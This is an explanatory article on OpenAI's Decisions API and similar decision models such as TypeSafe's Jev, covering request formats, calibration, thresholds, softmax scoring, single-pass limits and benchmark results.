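# OpenAI's Decisions API and its general release in October 2026

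## What is the Decisions API, and what did OpenAI release in October 2026?

The Decisions API is a paid OpenAI service for software that needs a quick answer from a short list. A developer provides a question and its possible answers, and the service returns its pick with a probability or confidence score. It does not write text. OpenAI announced the API at its developer day on 29 September 2026, opened a public beta on 6 October and made it generally available on 22 October. It runs on GPT-6 Luna, a small, low-cost model released on 22 September, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026).

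An API (application programming interface) lets one program request something from another, usually over the internet and without a person in between. OpenAI's developer documentation uses the US National Weather Service as an example. A program sends a latitude and longitude to the service's API and gets back the code of the local forecast office and a position on a grid. It then sends those in a second request and receives the forecast. APIs for language models work the same way, except that the input and output are usually text.

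### Why software that needs one word should not pay for a paragraph

A customer might write to a software company, "You charged me twice for October and nobody picks up the phone." The company's help-desk program has to send this ticket to one of four teams (billing, technical faults, account access or sales), so it only needs a model to return the word "billing".

An ordinary language model call does much more work than that. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the ticket, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one to begin the reply, adds it to the text, and runs again to find the next. A sixty-token reply takes sixty of these rounds, which have to run one after another. GPT-6 Luna is also a reasoning model, so it can write out its working before the reply, which takes additional time.

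The help-desk program then has to extract "billing" from a polite sentence. Many developers ask for a single word or a rigid format instead, but the model still has to write the answer, which usually comes with no indication of the model's confidence. Some models can report the probabilities of the tokens they write, but GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's larger model from September 2026, doesn't offer this option.

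OpenAI also charges five times as much for a token that Luna writes as for one that it reads, so a sixty-token reply costs as much as a ticket of three hundred tokens. The total for one ticket is far below a cent, so the case for a separate service depends on volume. OpenAI's 22 October announcement, *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026), makes this case. It describes classifying inputs, routing requests and choosing the next action as constant tasks for applications and agents (programs in which a model carries out a task over many steps), and says that "at scale, their latency and cost add up."

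A decision model returns one of a set of answers fixed in advance, with a probability, instead of writing text. The help-desk program might receive only "billing" and 0.93. The Decisions API takes three types of question, all of which could apply to the ticket: whether the customer wants a refund (a predicate), which team should have the ticket (a choice), and how urgent it is on an ordered scale (a score). *OpenAI 推出 Decisions API，与 Jev 正面竞争* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the developer day, lists sorting tickets by subject, priority and team among the service's uses. It also lists content moderation, where the fixed answers might be to allow a post, limit its reach or send it to a human reviewer.

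### Latency, p95, calibration and threshold

Latency is the time from request to answer. It varies between requests, so some customers can wait a long time even when the average is low. Engineers therefore often quote the p95, the time within which 95% of requests are answered. Ajeet Grewal, an engineer at Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, gave a p95 of under 280 milliseconds for the Decisions API, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a close report of the announcement. If the help desk saw the same figure, 95 of every 100 tickets would be assigned to a team within 280 milliseconds, and the other five could take much longer.

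A 5% chance of a slow answer adds up when an agent makes many decisions in a row. Over twenty decisions, the chance of at least one slow answer is about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰), if the delays are independent.

Calibration is how closely the probabilities a model assigns to its answers match how often those answers are right. Suppose a model labels 1,000 tickets "billing", each with a probability of 80%. The model is well calibrated at that level if about 800 of them are billing matters, and overconfident if only 600 are. Accuracy is a separate property, so a model can be fairly accurate but badly calibrated if it sends 80% of tickets to the right team but assigns a 99% probability to every choice.

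This matters because the company uses the number to decide which tickets to handle automatically. Its program might forward any ticket at 90% or above and pass the rest to a member of staff or a stronger model, which is called escalation. Here 90% is the threshold, the probability at or above which software acts on an answer without asking anyone. The right threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A refund sent to the wrong account is much worse than a ticket sent to the wrong queue, which wastes a few minutes of someone's time. The threshold is also only as reliable as the calibration. If answers marked 90% are right only 70% of the time, three in ten of those tickets will be sent to the wrong place without anyone checking them.

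### Preview, beta, general availability

OpenAI held its developer day at Fort Mason in San Francisco (Scribner, 2026, *The 5 biggest announcements from OpenAI's blockbuster AI conference*, Axios). In *Vibe Check*, Shipper (2026) counted more than twenty new products and features there, including persistent agents inside ChatGPT and a set of office applications. He picked out five that mattered and thought the Decisions API "could be the biggest of the five", though he said much would depend on the price. He had tried it before the event, but most developers got only a preview on 29 September. The changelog entries for that day include a new model and a faster service tier, but not the Decisions API.

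A week later, on 6 October, OpenAI released the Decisions API with GPT-6 Luna in public beta, meaning customers could use it while OpenAI was still changing it. Developers started using it at once. That evening, Willison published a plugin that connects the API to LLM, his command-line tool for working with language models (*Release*, 2026). He had GPT-6 Astra read OpenAI's documentation and write the plugin. To demonstrate it, he submitted a photograph of two pelicans, asked whether it contained any mammals, and got back a probability of 0.0. OpenAI was already charging ten cents per million input tokens.

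Developers could use the API in beta from 6 October, sixteen days before it became generally available on 22 October. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 (2026) led its article *OpenAI给GPT-6装上“快脑”！100毫秒做决策，API全面开放* with the news that OpenAI had opened the API to all customers. That sounds like a first opening, although the article gives the beta date further down. General availability is the stage after beta, when a supplier offers a product as ready for regular use, which matters to a company deciding whether to put its live ticket queue on the service.

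### What changed between the beta and 22 October

The core of the product didn't change. The changelog lists GPT-6 Luna as the model on both dates. The input price OpenAI published on 22 October was the same as the one Willison had reported on the first day of the beta, and the three question types were also unchanged. The main speed claim, that the Decisions API is roughly ten times faster than Luna through OpenAI's ordinary Responses API, had circulated since the developer day. The additions affect what developers can send, how much they can send, and where the processing happens.

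The limit on questions rose from 200 to 400 per request. A help desk could ask every question on its checklist about a ticket in one request without reaching the limit.

Prompt caching is probably worth more to a busy customer. Many requests repeat the same material. For example, the help desk might send its refund policy with every ticket so that the model can judge each complaint against it. With caching, OpenAI reuses its earlier processing of the repeated text and charges a tenth of the usual input price for it.

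Developers can also now pass data as native JSON, a standard format in which programs exchange named values. They can send the customer's account record, with its plan, start date and last two invoices, without first converting it to text.

The beta already accepted images as context, the material that a question is about, such as Willison's pelicans. Since 22 October, developers can also put images in the instructions for an individual question. For example, the help desk could show the model a picture of a known error window and ask whether the customer's screenshot contains the same one.

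OpenAI added "inference residency" in the US and the EU, which lets customers have the model's computation done within that region. This matters to companies with legal or contractual limits on where their data may travel. OpenAI also added capacity in several parts of Asia, which Newsroom America reports as a way to reduce latency, so customers there may get faster answers. The announcement includes no inference residency option for Asia. Eligible customers can separately ask for zero data retention, under which OpenAI does not keep the content of their requests.

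The remaining addition is the link to GPT-Live, OpenAI's model for spoken conversation, which can listen and talk at the same time. The link is correctly listed in the announcement as added since the public beta began, but the changelog dates it to 15 October, so beta users had it a week before general availability. OpenAI describes two ways to use it. GPT-Live can call the Decisions API itself during a conversation, or the developer's application can request a decision each time a new piece of the transcript arrives. If the customer with the double charge had phoned, software could choose "billing" and bring up the invoices while the customer was still talking. Andrew Hsu, chief technology officer of the language-learning company Speak, said the link cut the time to the next action from 1.4 seconds to 0.13 in the company's own tests.

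### Where the name "System One" comes from

Articles about the Decisions API often mention "System One models". The name belongs to TypeSafe, a start-up founded in 2024. TypeSafe released its decision model, Jev, on 15 September, two weeks before OpenAI's developer day. 智东西 describes Jev as TypeSafe's first System One model.

The name "System One" evidently refers to psychologist Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), which divides thought into two systems. System 1 is quick and automatic and answers 2 + 2 without effort. System 2 is slow and deliberate, and most people need it for 17 × 24. Kahneman's book made these labels famous, but he took them from two other psychologists, Keith Stanovich and Richard West. The name makes sense for a model that answers immediately and doesn't show its working.

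OpenAI does not seem to use that term. It writes of "typed answers" in the changelog and "questions with bounded answers" in the October announcement. According to the summary of OpenAI's *Decisions*, the developer guide, the API can check conditions, select from fixed options and score material against a rubric. The developer-day coverage also uses other descriptions. 杨 presents the service as an API for real-time classification and routing. Shipper calls it OpenAI's answer to Jev and describes Jev as a "smart if-then statement", and Willison calls it "Jev-style".

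The name has still spread beyond TypeSafe. The research firm AIMultiple publishes a System One Index that ranks OpenAI's service alongside Jev, although the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis calls its own ranking the Decision Index. OpenAI may not have wanted to advertise a competitor's term. The label would also have been a slightly odd fit. OpenAI sells GPT-6 Luna as a reasoning model, which is closer to Kahneman's System 2, and it built the Decisions API by changing how Luna runs instead of training a new model for fast answers.

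## What does a developer send, and what comes back?

A developer sends some material and a list of questions about it, and gets back one answer to each question. The request uses POST, the standard web method for sending data to a server, and goes to `/v1/decisions`, a separate address from the one for ordinary language model calls. Each request includes an API key, a secret string that OpenAI uses to identify and bill the customer.

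Suppose the help desk's double-charged customer ("You charged me twice for October and nobody picks up the phone") attaches a photo of a card statement with two identical payments on it. The company wants to know whether the customer wants a refund, which team should take the ticket, and how severe the problem is. In outline, the request might look like this:

```
{
  "model": "gpt-6-luna",
  "input": [ the customer's message and the photo ],
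  "questions": [
    {
      "name": "refund_wanted",
      "type": "predicate",
      "instructions": "Does the customer want money back, even if
                       they do not use the word refund?"
    },
    {
      "name": "team",
      "type": "choice",
      "instructions": "Which team should handle the main problem?",
      "choices": ["billing", "technical_faults",
                  "account_access", "sales", "other"]
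    },
    {
      "name": "severity",
      "type": "score",
      "instructions": "How much financial harm does the customer report?",
      "levels": [
        { "label": "low",
          "description": "No money wrongly taken" },
        { "label": "medium",
          "description": "Money wrongly taken, no further harm" },
        { "label": "high",
          "description": "Money wrongly taken, and further harm,
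                          such as an overdrawn account" }
      ]
    }
  ]
}
```

The questions are illustrative. The layout follows an example by Ganglani (2026), in *OpenAI Decisions API Tutorial [2026]*, a guide for programmers published the day after the beta opened. OpenAI may have changed some details since, so anyone writing real code should check the current reference, especially for how to write `choices` and `levels`.

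### The request, field by field

The `model` field has only one possible value so far, `gpt-6-luna`.

The `input` field holds the context. In Ganglani's example, it is a list containing one user message, much as in an ordinary language model call. The help desk would put the ticket and the photo there. It could also add the account record as JSON, so the model has both the company's list of October payments and the customer's photo of them.

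*OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* lists text, images and JSON as the kinds of context a developer can send. It doesn't list audio, so if the customer had phoned, the developer would have to send a transcript.

Each entry in `questions` has a name, a type and instructions. The developer makes up the name, and it comes back with the answer, so the program can look up the answer to `team` without relying on the order of the list. Ganglani advises keeping names stable because they also appear on dashboards and in alerts. If someone renames `refund_wanted` to `wants_refund` in March, the company's chart of refund requests will appear to stop that month.

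The instructions contain the question and any image that only this question needs. The customer's photo belongs in `input`, because all the questions may need it.

A developer doesn't list answers for a predicate, but has to list the options for a choice and the levels, in order, for a score. In Ganglani's version, each option is only a label, while each level has a label and a description. Any explanation of what an option such as "account access" covers therefore has to go in the instructions.

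Nothing in this request sets the length or format of the reply, because the question type already determines what kind of answer comes back.

### What a predicate returns

Willison's *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0* (2026) includes the full answer to his question about mammals in the pelican photo:

```
{"type": "predicate", "name": "evaluation", "probability": 0.0}
```

There are three fields. `type` repeats the kind of question, and `name` is the question's label. Willison's command didn't include the word "evaluation", so his plugin presumably filled it in. `probability` is the model's estimate, from 0 to 1, that the condition is true. Pelicans are birds, so 0.0 is the correct end of the scale. One easy photo demonstrates the format well but provides very little evidence about accuracy.

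The answer has no field for "yes" or "no", so the developer's program has to decide by comparing the probability with a threshold. In *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, written with Hamel Husain, Saha (2026) warns that people use a threshold of 0.5 without checking whether it suits their task.

A predicate's probability, *p*, is the chance that the condition holds, not the chance that the program's final answer is right. A `refund_wanted` value of 0.02 means high confidence that the customer doesn't want a refund. A program that reads this as "no" should be right about 98% of the time, if the model is well calibrated. When a program answers "yes" above 0.5 and "no" below it, the confidence in its answer is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*.

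A predicate is in doubt when its value is near the middle of the scale. If the help desk used the same 90% rule for predicates that it uses for choosing a team, it would needlessly send staff every ticket where the customer clearly doesn't want a refund.

### What a choice returns

A choice returns one of the developer's options. For the double charge, it might return, for example, "billing" with a probability of 0.96. Confidence here most naturally means the probability of the selected option, and what counts as high depends on the number of options. On a predicate, 0.5 means that true and false are equally likely. With five teams to choose from, random guessing would be right 20% of the time, so 0.5 for one team is well above chance, though probably still too low to act on without checking.

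It is less clear whether the other four teams also get a probability. Ganglani describes the response in general as typed answers with probabilities. *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* mentions only the selected option for a choice, and uses the word "probability" for the predicate, not the choice.

This matters when the result is close. Suppose "billing" comes back at 0.55. The remaining 0.45 might all belong to "account access", in which case a member of staff could reasonably copy in both teams. Or it might be spread thinly over everything else, which would suggest that the ticket is vague and that someone should ask the customer for details. A developer can't tell these cases apart from the 0.55 alone. Before writing a program that depends on the runner-up, a developer should print a complete answer, as Ganglani's sample code does, to see what is available.

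A developer can also avoid the problem by replacing the choice with one predicate per team, such as "Does this ticket need the billing team?" and "Does this ticket need the account access team?" Each team then gets its own probability. These don't have to add up to 1, because a customer who has been charged twice and locked out of their account may need both teams. A choice would force the model to pick one. The drawback is that the program has to decide what to do when two teams come back at 0.9, or when none does.

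### What a score returns

A score rates the context against the developer's ordered levels. The double charge should score "medium" on the scale above, because the customer has lost money but reports no further harm.

However, "rates" could mean that the program receives the label of the most likely level, a number, or a probability for each level, and these can lead to different actions. For example, suppose the model gives "low" a probability of 0.1, "medium" 0.6 and "high" 0.3. The most likely level is medium. If the levels count as 1, 2 and 3, the average is 2.2 (0.1 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 3), which is a little above medium, so these two summaries roughly agree.

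Suppose the photo is blurred, and the statement could show either an overdrawn account or an ordinary month with no error. The model might assign 0.5 to "low", 0.5 to "high" and 0 to "medium". The average would be 2, which is the value for "medium". A company that receives only the average can't distinguish this ticket from a clear case of medium severity. If it is worried about missing serious cases, it could add a predicate for the top level alone, such as "Does the customer report an overdrawn account?"

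Unlike the options of a choice, the levels of a score have an order. If the right team is "billing", every other team is equally wrong. On a severity scale, rating a "high" case as "medium" is a smaller mistake than rating it "low". A developer who offers low, medium and high as the options of a choice loses the information about their order.

### How many questions, and can they see each other's answers?

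A request can contain up to 400 questions. The beta limit was 200, and tutorials and saved copies of the guide from before 22 October may still give that number. A company with a 900-item checklist now needs three requests instead of five.

*OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* doesn't give a maximum number of options in a choice or a maximum context size. The context size must have a limit, because every language model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can handle at once. A help-desk ticket is unlikely to come near it, but a developer asking about a thousand-page contract should check the limit first.

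Ganglani advises putting all the questions about one piece of material in the same request, where they share the input. If the ticket and photo came to 1,000 tokens, checking six predicates in separate calls would mean sending 6,000 tokens of context to get the same six answers.

In his example, the questions share the same input, but none refers to another's answer. It is safest to write each question as though it were the only one, in case the model can't see its other answers. "If the customer wants a refund, how urgent is it?" is risky because it depends on `refund_wanted`. "Which of the remaining teams should also be told?" is risky too.

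A developer can still ask follow-up questions. The help desk may want to know what kind of billing problem a customer has, but only if the ticket belongs to billing. It could wait for the first answer and then send a second request, which doubles the waiting time. Or it could ask about the kind of billing problem, technical fault and access problem all at once, and have its program use only the answer that applies. Since there is room for 400 questions, the second approach will usually be better. Each follow-up needs a "not applicable" option, because the model will answer questions about technical faults even for customers who have none.

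If the model answers each question separately, the answers can also contradict each other. For example, `team` might come back as "sales" while `refund_wanted` is at 0.95. The format doesn't prevent this, so the program has to check for contradictions. A contradiction is a fairly good sign that a person should read the ticket.

### Writing questions that the model can answer well

The developer can't ask for clarification of an answer, and the answer can't include a note that none of the options really fits. Any ambiguity in the wording therefore directly affects the number returned. Most of the remedies are the same as for a questionnaire.

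The exact wording of the condition matters most in a predicate. Ganglani asks whether a customer is "explicitly requesting a refund or return", and his sample customer writes that they need a refund, so the answer is yes. The double-charged customer never mentions a refund, so a low probability would be correct under that strict wording, and the company would miss someone who obviously wants their money back. This is why the condition in the request above covers customers who want their money back "even if they do not use the word refund". Which wording is better depends on what the company plans to do with the answer. If it issues refunds automatically, it may well want the strict version.

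Asking for something that the context doesn't contain is also a mistake. The answer to "Is the customer entitled to a refund?" depends on the company's refund policy, so the request has to include the policy. The billing database shows whether the company really took two payments, so there is no reason to ask a model for a probability.

**Each question should contain only one condition.** "Is the customer angry and asking for a refund?" contains two. A low probability could mean that the customer is calm, doesn't want a refund, or both, and the program has no way to distinguish these cases. It is better to ask two questions and combine the answers. If "angry" comes back at 0.9 and "wants a refund" at 0.8, the probability that both are true is 0.72 only if the two are independent. Angry customers are probably more likely to want refunds, so the two probably aren't independent. If the company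 doesn't know how they are related, it can conclude only that the joint probability is between 0.7 (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) and 0.8 (the smaller of the two). If it needs a more precise figure, it should also ask about the combination.

**The options should not overlap.** Suppose the help desk had both a "billing" team and a "payments" team. The double charge fits either, so the model might give 0.49 to one and 0.48 to the other. With a top probability of only 0.49, the program would pass the ticket to a person, even though the customer's problem was clear. The company can fix the overlap by merging the two options or by stating in the instructions that "payments" covers only failed cards.

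A ticket can involve more than one team, even when the teams' responsibilities don't overlap. This customer has a billing problem and also complains that nobody answers the phone. Ganglani's sample question uses the phrase "primary issue" to handle such cases, and the request above uses "main problem" for the same reason. A company with a firm rule should state it in the request, because "If money is involved, choose billing" leaves much less to interpretation than "main".

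An **"other" option** gives the model a place to put help desk tickets that don't belong to any team, such as job applications, advertisements and messages meant for a different company. Without it, the model still has to choose a team, and may give that team a high probability, because the probability only compares the options on the list. An advertisement for office furniture, for example, is more like a sales matter than a technical fault. The share of tickets marked "other" is also useful to track. If it grows from 3% to 10%, customers have probably started writing about something the list doesn't cover.

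**Levels with descriptions** define what each number on a scale means. Without descriptions, "Rate the severity from 1 to 5" leaves the meaning of a 3 up to the model. The Beaufort wind scale describes what an observer can see at each level, such as leaves rustling at force 2 and umbrellas becoming hard to use at force 6, so two people can use it independently and get the same number.

The descriptions also have to suit the tickets. Ganglani's sample scale is for a company that sells devices. Its lowest level is a minor inconvenience with no device failure, and its highest is an unusable device or a safety risk. That suits his customer, whose screen arrived shattered. A double charge doesn't involve device failure, so it would probably be rated "low" on this scale, even if the second payment had emptied the customer's bank account. The scale in the request above measures financial harm instead,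 so it would be equally unsuitable for a shattered screen. A company that gets both kinds of ticket should use two scores.

An easy way to test a question is to have two staff members answer it for the same twenty old tickets. If they disagree about five of them, the wording needs work, and no model's answers will satisfy both people.

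## How can a model answer without writing text?

A language model computes a score for every possible next token before it writes anything, and a decision model can take its answer from those scores. When the double-charge ticket arrives, the model turns each token of the text into a long list of numbers and runs the lists through dozens of layers. Each layer adjusts a token's numbers based on the other tokens (in most current models, only the earlier ones). By the last layer, the numbers at the final token reflect the whole prompt. The model uses them to give every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The higher the score, the more likely that token is to come next.

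A forward pass is one trip through the model's layers. The whole ticket is available from the start, so the hardware can process all its tokens in a single pass. Writing a sixty-token reply then takes 59 more passes, one after another. A decision model can stop after the first pass and keep only the scores of the allowed answers.

Names such as "account access" take up more than one token, so simple systems label the options A, B, C and so on. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on plain versions of Qwen, a family of open-weight language models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The prompt contains the document, the question and the lettered options, asks for the letter only, and ends with "Answer:". The next token should be a letter, but the researchers read each letter's score instead of having the model write one.

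### From scores to probabilities

Scores can be any size, so a formula called softmax converts them into probabilities that add up to 1. For K options with scores z₁ to zₖ, the probability of option i is:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₖ))

Here e is the constant 2.718. Suppose the help desk offers three teams, and the model gives their letters these invented scores:

| Option | Score (z) | e^z | Probability |
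|---|---|---|---|
| A: billing | 4.0 | 54.6 | 0.844 |
| B: account access | 2.0 | 7.4 | 0.114 |
| C: sales | 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.042 |

The three values of e^z add up to 64.7, and 54.6 / 64.7 is 0.844. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between the scores, so adding 10 to all three scores would not change them. A predicate uses the same calculation with two options. If "yes" scores 3.2 and "no" scores 0.7, the probability of "yes" is 1 / (1 + e^(−2.5)), or about 0.92.

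A developer can divide every score by the same number, called the temperature, before applying softmax. A temperature above 1 lowers such a system's confidence without changing its pick. At a temperature of 2, "billing" still has the highest probability, but it drops to 0.63.

Softmax over the listed options also discards how much probability they had in total, so leaving out an "other" option is risky. Suppose the ticket is an advertisement for office furniture, and the model's most likely next word is "None". Across the whole vocabulary, the letters A, B and C might get only 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.7% of the probability. Softmax rescales them to add up to 1, giving 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, so the program receives "sales" at 70%.

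An ordinary language model prompted for a single letter, with reasoning switched off, does nearly the same computation but usually doesn't return the scores.

### What OpenAI and TypeSafe have disclosed

OpenAI says the Decisions API "focuses Luna's intelligence" on questions with a fixed set of answers, but it doesn't appear to have published the architecture or training details. Its wording would fit equally well with an unchanged Luna whose answer scores OpenAI reads directly, a Luna trained further on decisions, or a Luna with a new component for scoring options.

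The response times suggest that the model writes little or nothing before it answers. Sierra's 95th-percentile response time was under 280 milliseconds. Even at 200 tokens a second, a model could write only 56 tokens in that time, and fewer after allowing for network delay and reading the input. The most likely explanation is that the model answers in a single pass, but this is an inference.

TypeSafe has described Jev in more detail, though not enough for anyone to reproduce it. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, TypeSafe's founder, Almeida (2026), lists a new model architecture, a "parallel sampler" and a training method called Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions (RLCD). A sampler is the part of a language model system that picks the next token. Almeida writes that Jev's sampler produces all its outputs in a single query. If Jev works in one pass, parallel sampling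 may mean little more than reading out all the answers at the same time. TypeSafe published no weights and no model card, which usually summarizes a model's training and limits, according to Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026).

Outsiders have tried to work out the rest. Hume (2026), in *Jev's Architecture Unmasked*, sent Jev 10,000 API calls and studied how the answers and response times changed. He concluded that Jev takes its probabilities from inside a pretrained language model, reads the context once for all the questions, and then handles each question separately. He also thinks it reads text from start to finish, as GPT models do. Rašić (2026), in *Analyzing Jev, a new AI model*, compares Jev to a modernised BERT, a 2018 Google model that reads in both directions and that developers mostly use for classification, but calls this a guess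 and a simplification. Hume's conclusions are based on measurements, but response times can't prove how a model is built.

RLCD is the least documented part. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model according to rewards for its outputs, and the choice of reward determines whether the model's probabilities match actual frequencies. Suppose 70% of the tickets that look a certain way belong to billing. If the reward is 1 for a correct pick and 0 for a wrong one, always picking billing earns the most, so training pushes the probability of billing towards 100%.

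*Bongard* (Ding, Jin and Ji, 2026), a report on an open decision model of the same name, derives a reward that avoids this. The reward is 1 or 0 as before, minus the probability that the model gave to its pick. A model that gives billing 0.9 then earns 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 on average when it picks billing, so training lowers the probability. At 0.7 the average reward is zero and the probability stays the same. Bongard itself is trained more directly, because its training environments reveal the actual outcomes and the model can learn from those.

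TypeSafe may use either method or something else. The goal was not new. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) presented calibration-aware reinforcement learning in January, eight months before Jev came out.

### What is enough to build one

Programmers began publishing open imitations of Jev within days of its release. They can't reveal how Jev or the Decisions API works, but they do show how little is sufficient. Yang and colleagues and Ding and colleagues describe several of them:

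| System | What its makers trained | Where the probabilities come from |
|---|---|---|
| SemIf | Nothing: it uses Qwen as it is | Scores of the option letters |
| JevK5 | Small add-on weights for Qwen, and a temperature | Scores of the option letters |
| Kev | Small add-on weights for Qwen, and a scoring component | A comparison of each option with the model's final state |
| Bongard | Nearly all of a Google language model, and a scoring component | A score for each option, given the whole question |
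| Jev | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Decisions API | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

SemIf is the most informative example because it runs on a Qwen model with only four billion parameters and no extra training. Benchmark Heaven's *Jev-class decision models* (2026), a 20 September ranking of 21 systems, placed SemIf second with 74.7 points, behind Jev with 75.4. The score combines accuracy, calibration, speed and cost, and SemIf's low estimated price helped its score. The gap was wider on accuracy alone, where SemIf scored 86 and Jev scored 90.

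The basic technique is also older than Jev. Researchers have long scored language models on multiple-choice tests by reading the probabilities the models assign to the options. By June 2026, AIMS Foundations' *Source code for torch_measure.models.llm_judge* (2026) was similarly using the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as a model's judgment.

A known weakness of reading letters is that the order of the options can affect the answer. In Benchmark Heaven's tests, another system built on the small Qwen model scored 72% on a set of yes/no questions, but 21% on the same questions when "no" was listed before "yes". This is one reason to train a separate scoring component, as Kev's and Bongard's makers did. Option order also affects Jev. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) reports that Jev loses substantially more of its correct answers when the options are reordered than when the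 question is repeated in the same order.

A developer can test whether the order of the options affects the answer by sending the question twice, with the options reversed the second time. selfhypnosis-ai's *Qwen3.5-4B-Creative-Writing-Judge*, a small model that compares two pieces of writing, routinely swaps their positions. If the pick changes with the order, a person should look at the ticket, though a pick that stays the same may still be wrong.

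The open systems also show how one request can handle many questions efficiently. Bongard reads the context once, then processes a short, separate branch for each question. On one graphics card, 32 questions about the same context took 221 milliseconds in one request and 1.16 seconds as separate requests.

The branches don't see each other's answers, but adding a question can still change the answer to another. This can happen in Bongard's final version because it reads the instructions for all the questions along with the context. OpenAI has not said whether it can happen in the Decisions API. A developer can test for it by asking the same question alone and then in a long list.

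### What a model loses when it can't write its working

A forward pass runs through a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of steps that depend on one another. When a model writes out its working, each token becomes input for the next pass, so the model can take as many steps as the problem needs. Yang and colleagues cite proofs that models of this kind cannot solve some problems without writing out intermediate steps.

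According to *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, the most capable models can do arithmetic with two or three dependent steps, such as (3 + 4) × 2, in a single pass. That limit is low enough to matter in ordinary office work. TypeSafe warns in its own documentation that Jev cannot count, compare dates or do arithmetic, according to Botmonster Tech.

Yang and colleagues measured the problem with invented logs in which users join and leave projects. Jev correctly answered every question about what happened on a particular day, even in logs of 20,000 tokens. The researchers then asked which projects a user belonged to at the end, which meant combining all of that user's entries. With sixteen entries to combine, accuracy fell to between 53% and 80%, depending on the length of the log. In 134 of the 145 wrong answers, Jev gave an answer that had been true earlier in the log, as if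 it had missed the later entries.

Telling Jev to think step by step left its accuracy with sixteen entries at 61%, which makes sense for a model that has nowhere to write the steps. When the other users' entries were deleted, Jev got every question right. So it can combine sixteen updates in one pass, but not reliably when similar records surround them, as they do in real customer logs.

On logs of up to 8,000 tokens, Qwen3.8-27B, a larger Qwen model, correctly answered 77% of the questions with two or more updates when it had to answer in a single pass, and 96% when it could write its reasoning first. On 738 questions from existing tests, Jev correctly answered 97.5% of those that this Qwen model could solve in one pass, but only 74% of the 92 that it couldn't. Jev is most likely to fail on those 92 questions, but it got enough of them right that Yang and colleagues go too far in concluding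 that it cannot make a decision that a language model makes only by writing out steps.

Yang and colleagues tested whether learning to reason in writing helps a model answer without writing. They trained Kev twice, once from a basic Qwen model and once from a version that had learned to reason in writing. The smaller Kev scored 87.2% and 87.4% on the real questions, and the larger one scored 90.1% both times, so the reasoning training seemed to help only when the model could write. GPT-6 Luna is a reasoning model, but that ability probably adds little to the Decisions API if the API answers in one pass. None of these experiments included the API.

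The help desk can fix this by doing the calculations in ordinary code. Suppose the company automatically refunds a duplicate payment if the customer complains within 14 days. The second payment went through on 3 October and the ticket arrived on 19 October. To answer "Is this complaint within 14 days of the payment?", the model would have to find both dates and subtract them. The program can calculate that they are 16 days apart and leave the model to judge whether the customer is complaining about a duplicate payment.

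TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* to its documentation similarly recommends "gut-check" questions, which a knowledgeable person could answer in a few seconds, and advises developers to split up anything that needs longer thought.

### Can a decision model hallucinate?

Almeida writes that Jev "*can't* hallucinate". This is true in one sense, because softmax spreads probability only over the options in the request. If those don't include a refunds desk, the model can't send a ticket there. It also can't invent an invoice number or a court case, because it has no way to write one. Almeida says Jev never makes type errors, meaning answers of the wrong kind. This follows from the design, but it isn't unique to decision models. Developers can also restrict an ordinary language model to a fixed list, and Almeida accepts in a comparison table that generated text can contain valid structured values.

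But "hallucination" usually means a false answer that a model presents as true. A decision model can give one. If it returns "sales" at 0.97 for the double charge, the answer is on the list but wrong. Jev got 40 of Yang and colleagues' 738 questions wrong. The probability can also be baseless. Ding and colleagues report that Jev gave heads a probability of 0.80 on a fair coin toss.

A decision model can also repeat a mistake in its context. Yang and colleagues added a one-line summary to their logs that left out the latest update. When the outdated state was among the options, Jev chose it in 61% to 100% of cases, depending on the log, even though the full record was also available. The same could easily happen at the help desk. Suppose an agent writes "duplicate payment refunded" on the account, the bank rejects the refund the next day, and nobody updates the note. The model may then indicate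 that the customer has already been refunded.

A more accurate claim would be that the model cannot give an answer outside the list. That limit is still useful, because an invented team name can crash a program. But a wrong answer that looks valid is harder to notice than a crash.

### Is this only zero-shot classification?

Classification means sorting items into fixed categories, and spam filters have done it for decades. A traditional classifier learns from labelled examples, such as thousands of old tickets marked with the right team. Zero-shot classification needs only a description of the categories. Critics say decision models do zero-shot classification under a new name. Hume quotes a post on X that mocked Jev's launch as "12 million views for a JSON classifier".

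Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026), an explainer from a site that benchmarks decision models, largely concedes the point and says that Jev does zero-shot classification, but argues that this makes a practical difference. If the help desk opens a fifth team, it has to retrain a traditional classifier, but with Jev it only has to add a line to the request.

The range of tasks Jev can attempt supports this reply. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026), researchers at the University of Bonn ran it without any training on 37 datasets, from film reviews to content moderation. They also had it play text games, where a classifier with fixed labels would be no use because the available actions change at every step. Jev could attempt these games but often failed to complete them, finishing only 42% of 90 games in one set.

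However, the reply only answers people who confuse decision models with traditional classifiers. It doesn't show that zero-shot classification is new, and SemIf's results suggest that an ordinary language model could already do most of it. Hume has a better defence. He argues that an ordinary model's written "90% confident" is just more text, while Jev's probabilities come directly from the model after training against real outcomes. That would be an improvement if the probabilities are accurate, which has to be measured.

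Quality also varies a great deal among systems that do the same job. In Benchmark Heaven's comparison, GLiNER2, a general zero-shot classifier that isn't an imitation of Jev, scored 56 for accuracy against Jev's 90. The critics are right about the task and mostly right about the technique, but calling a system "just a classifier" gives little indication of how well it works.

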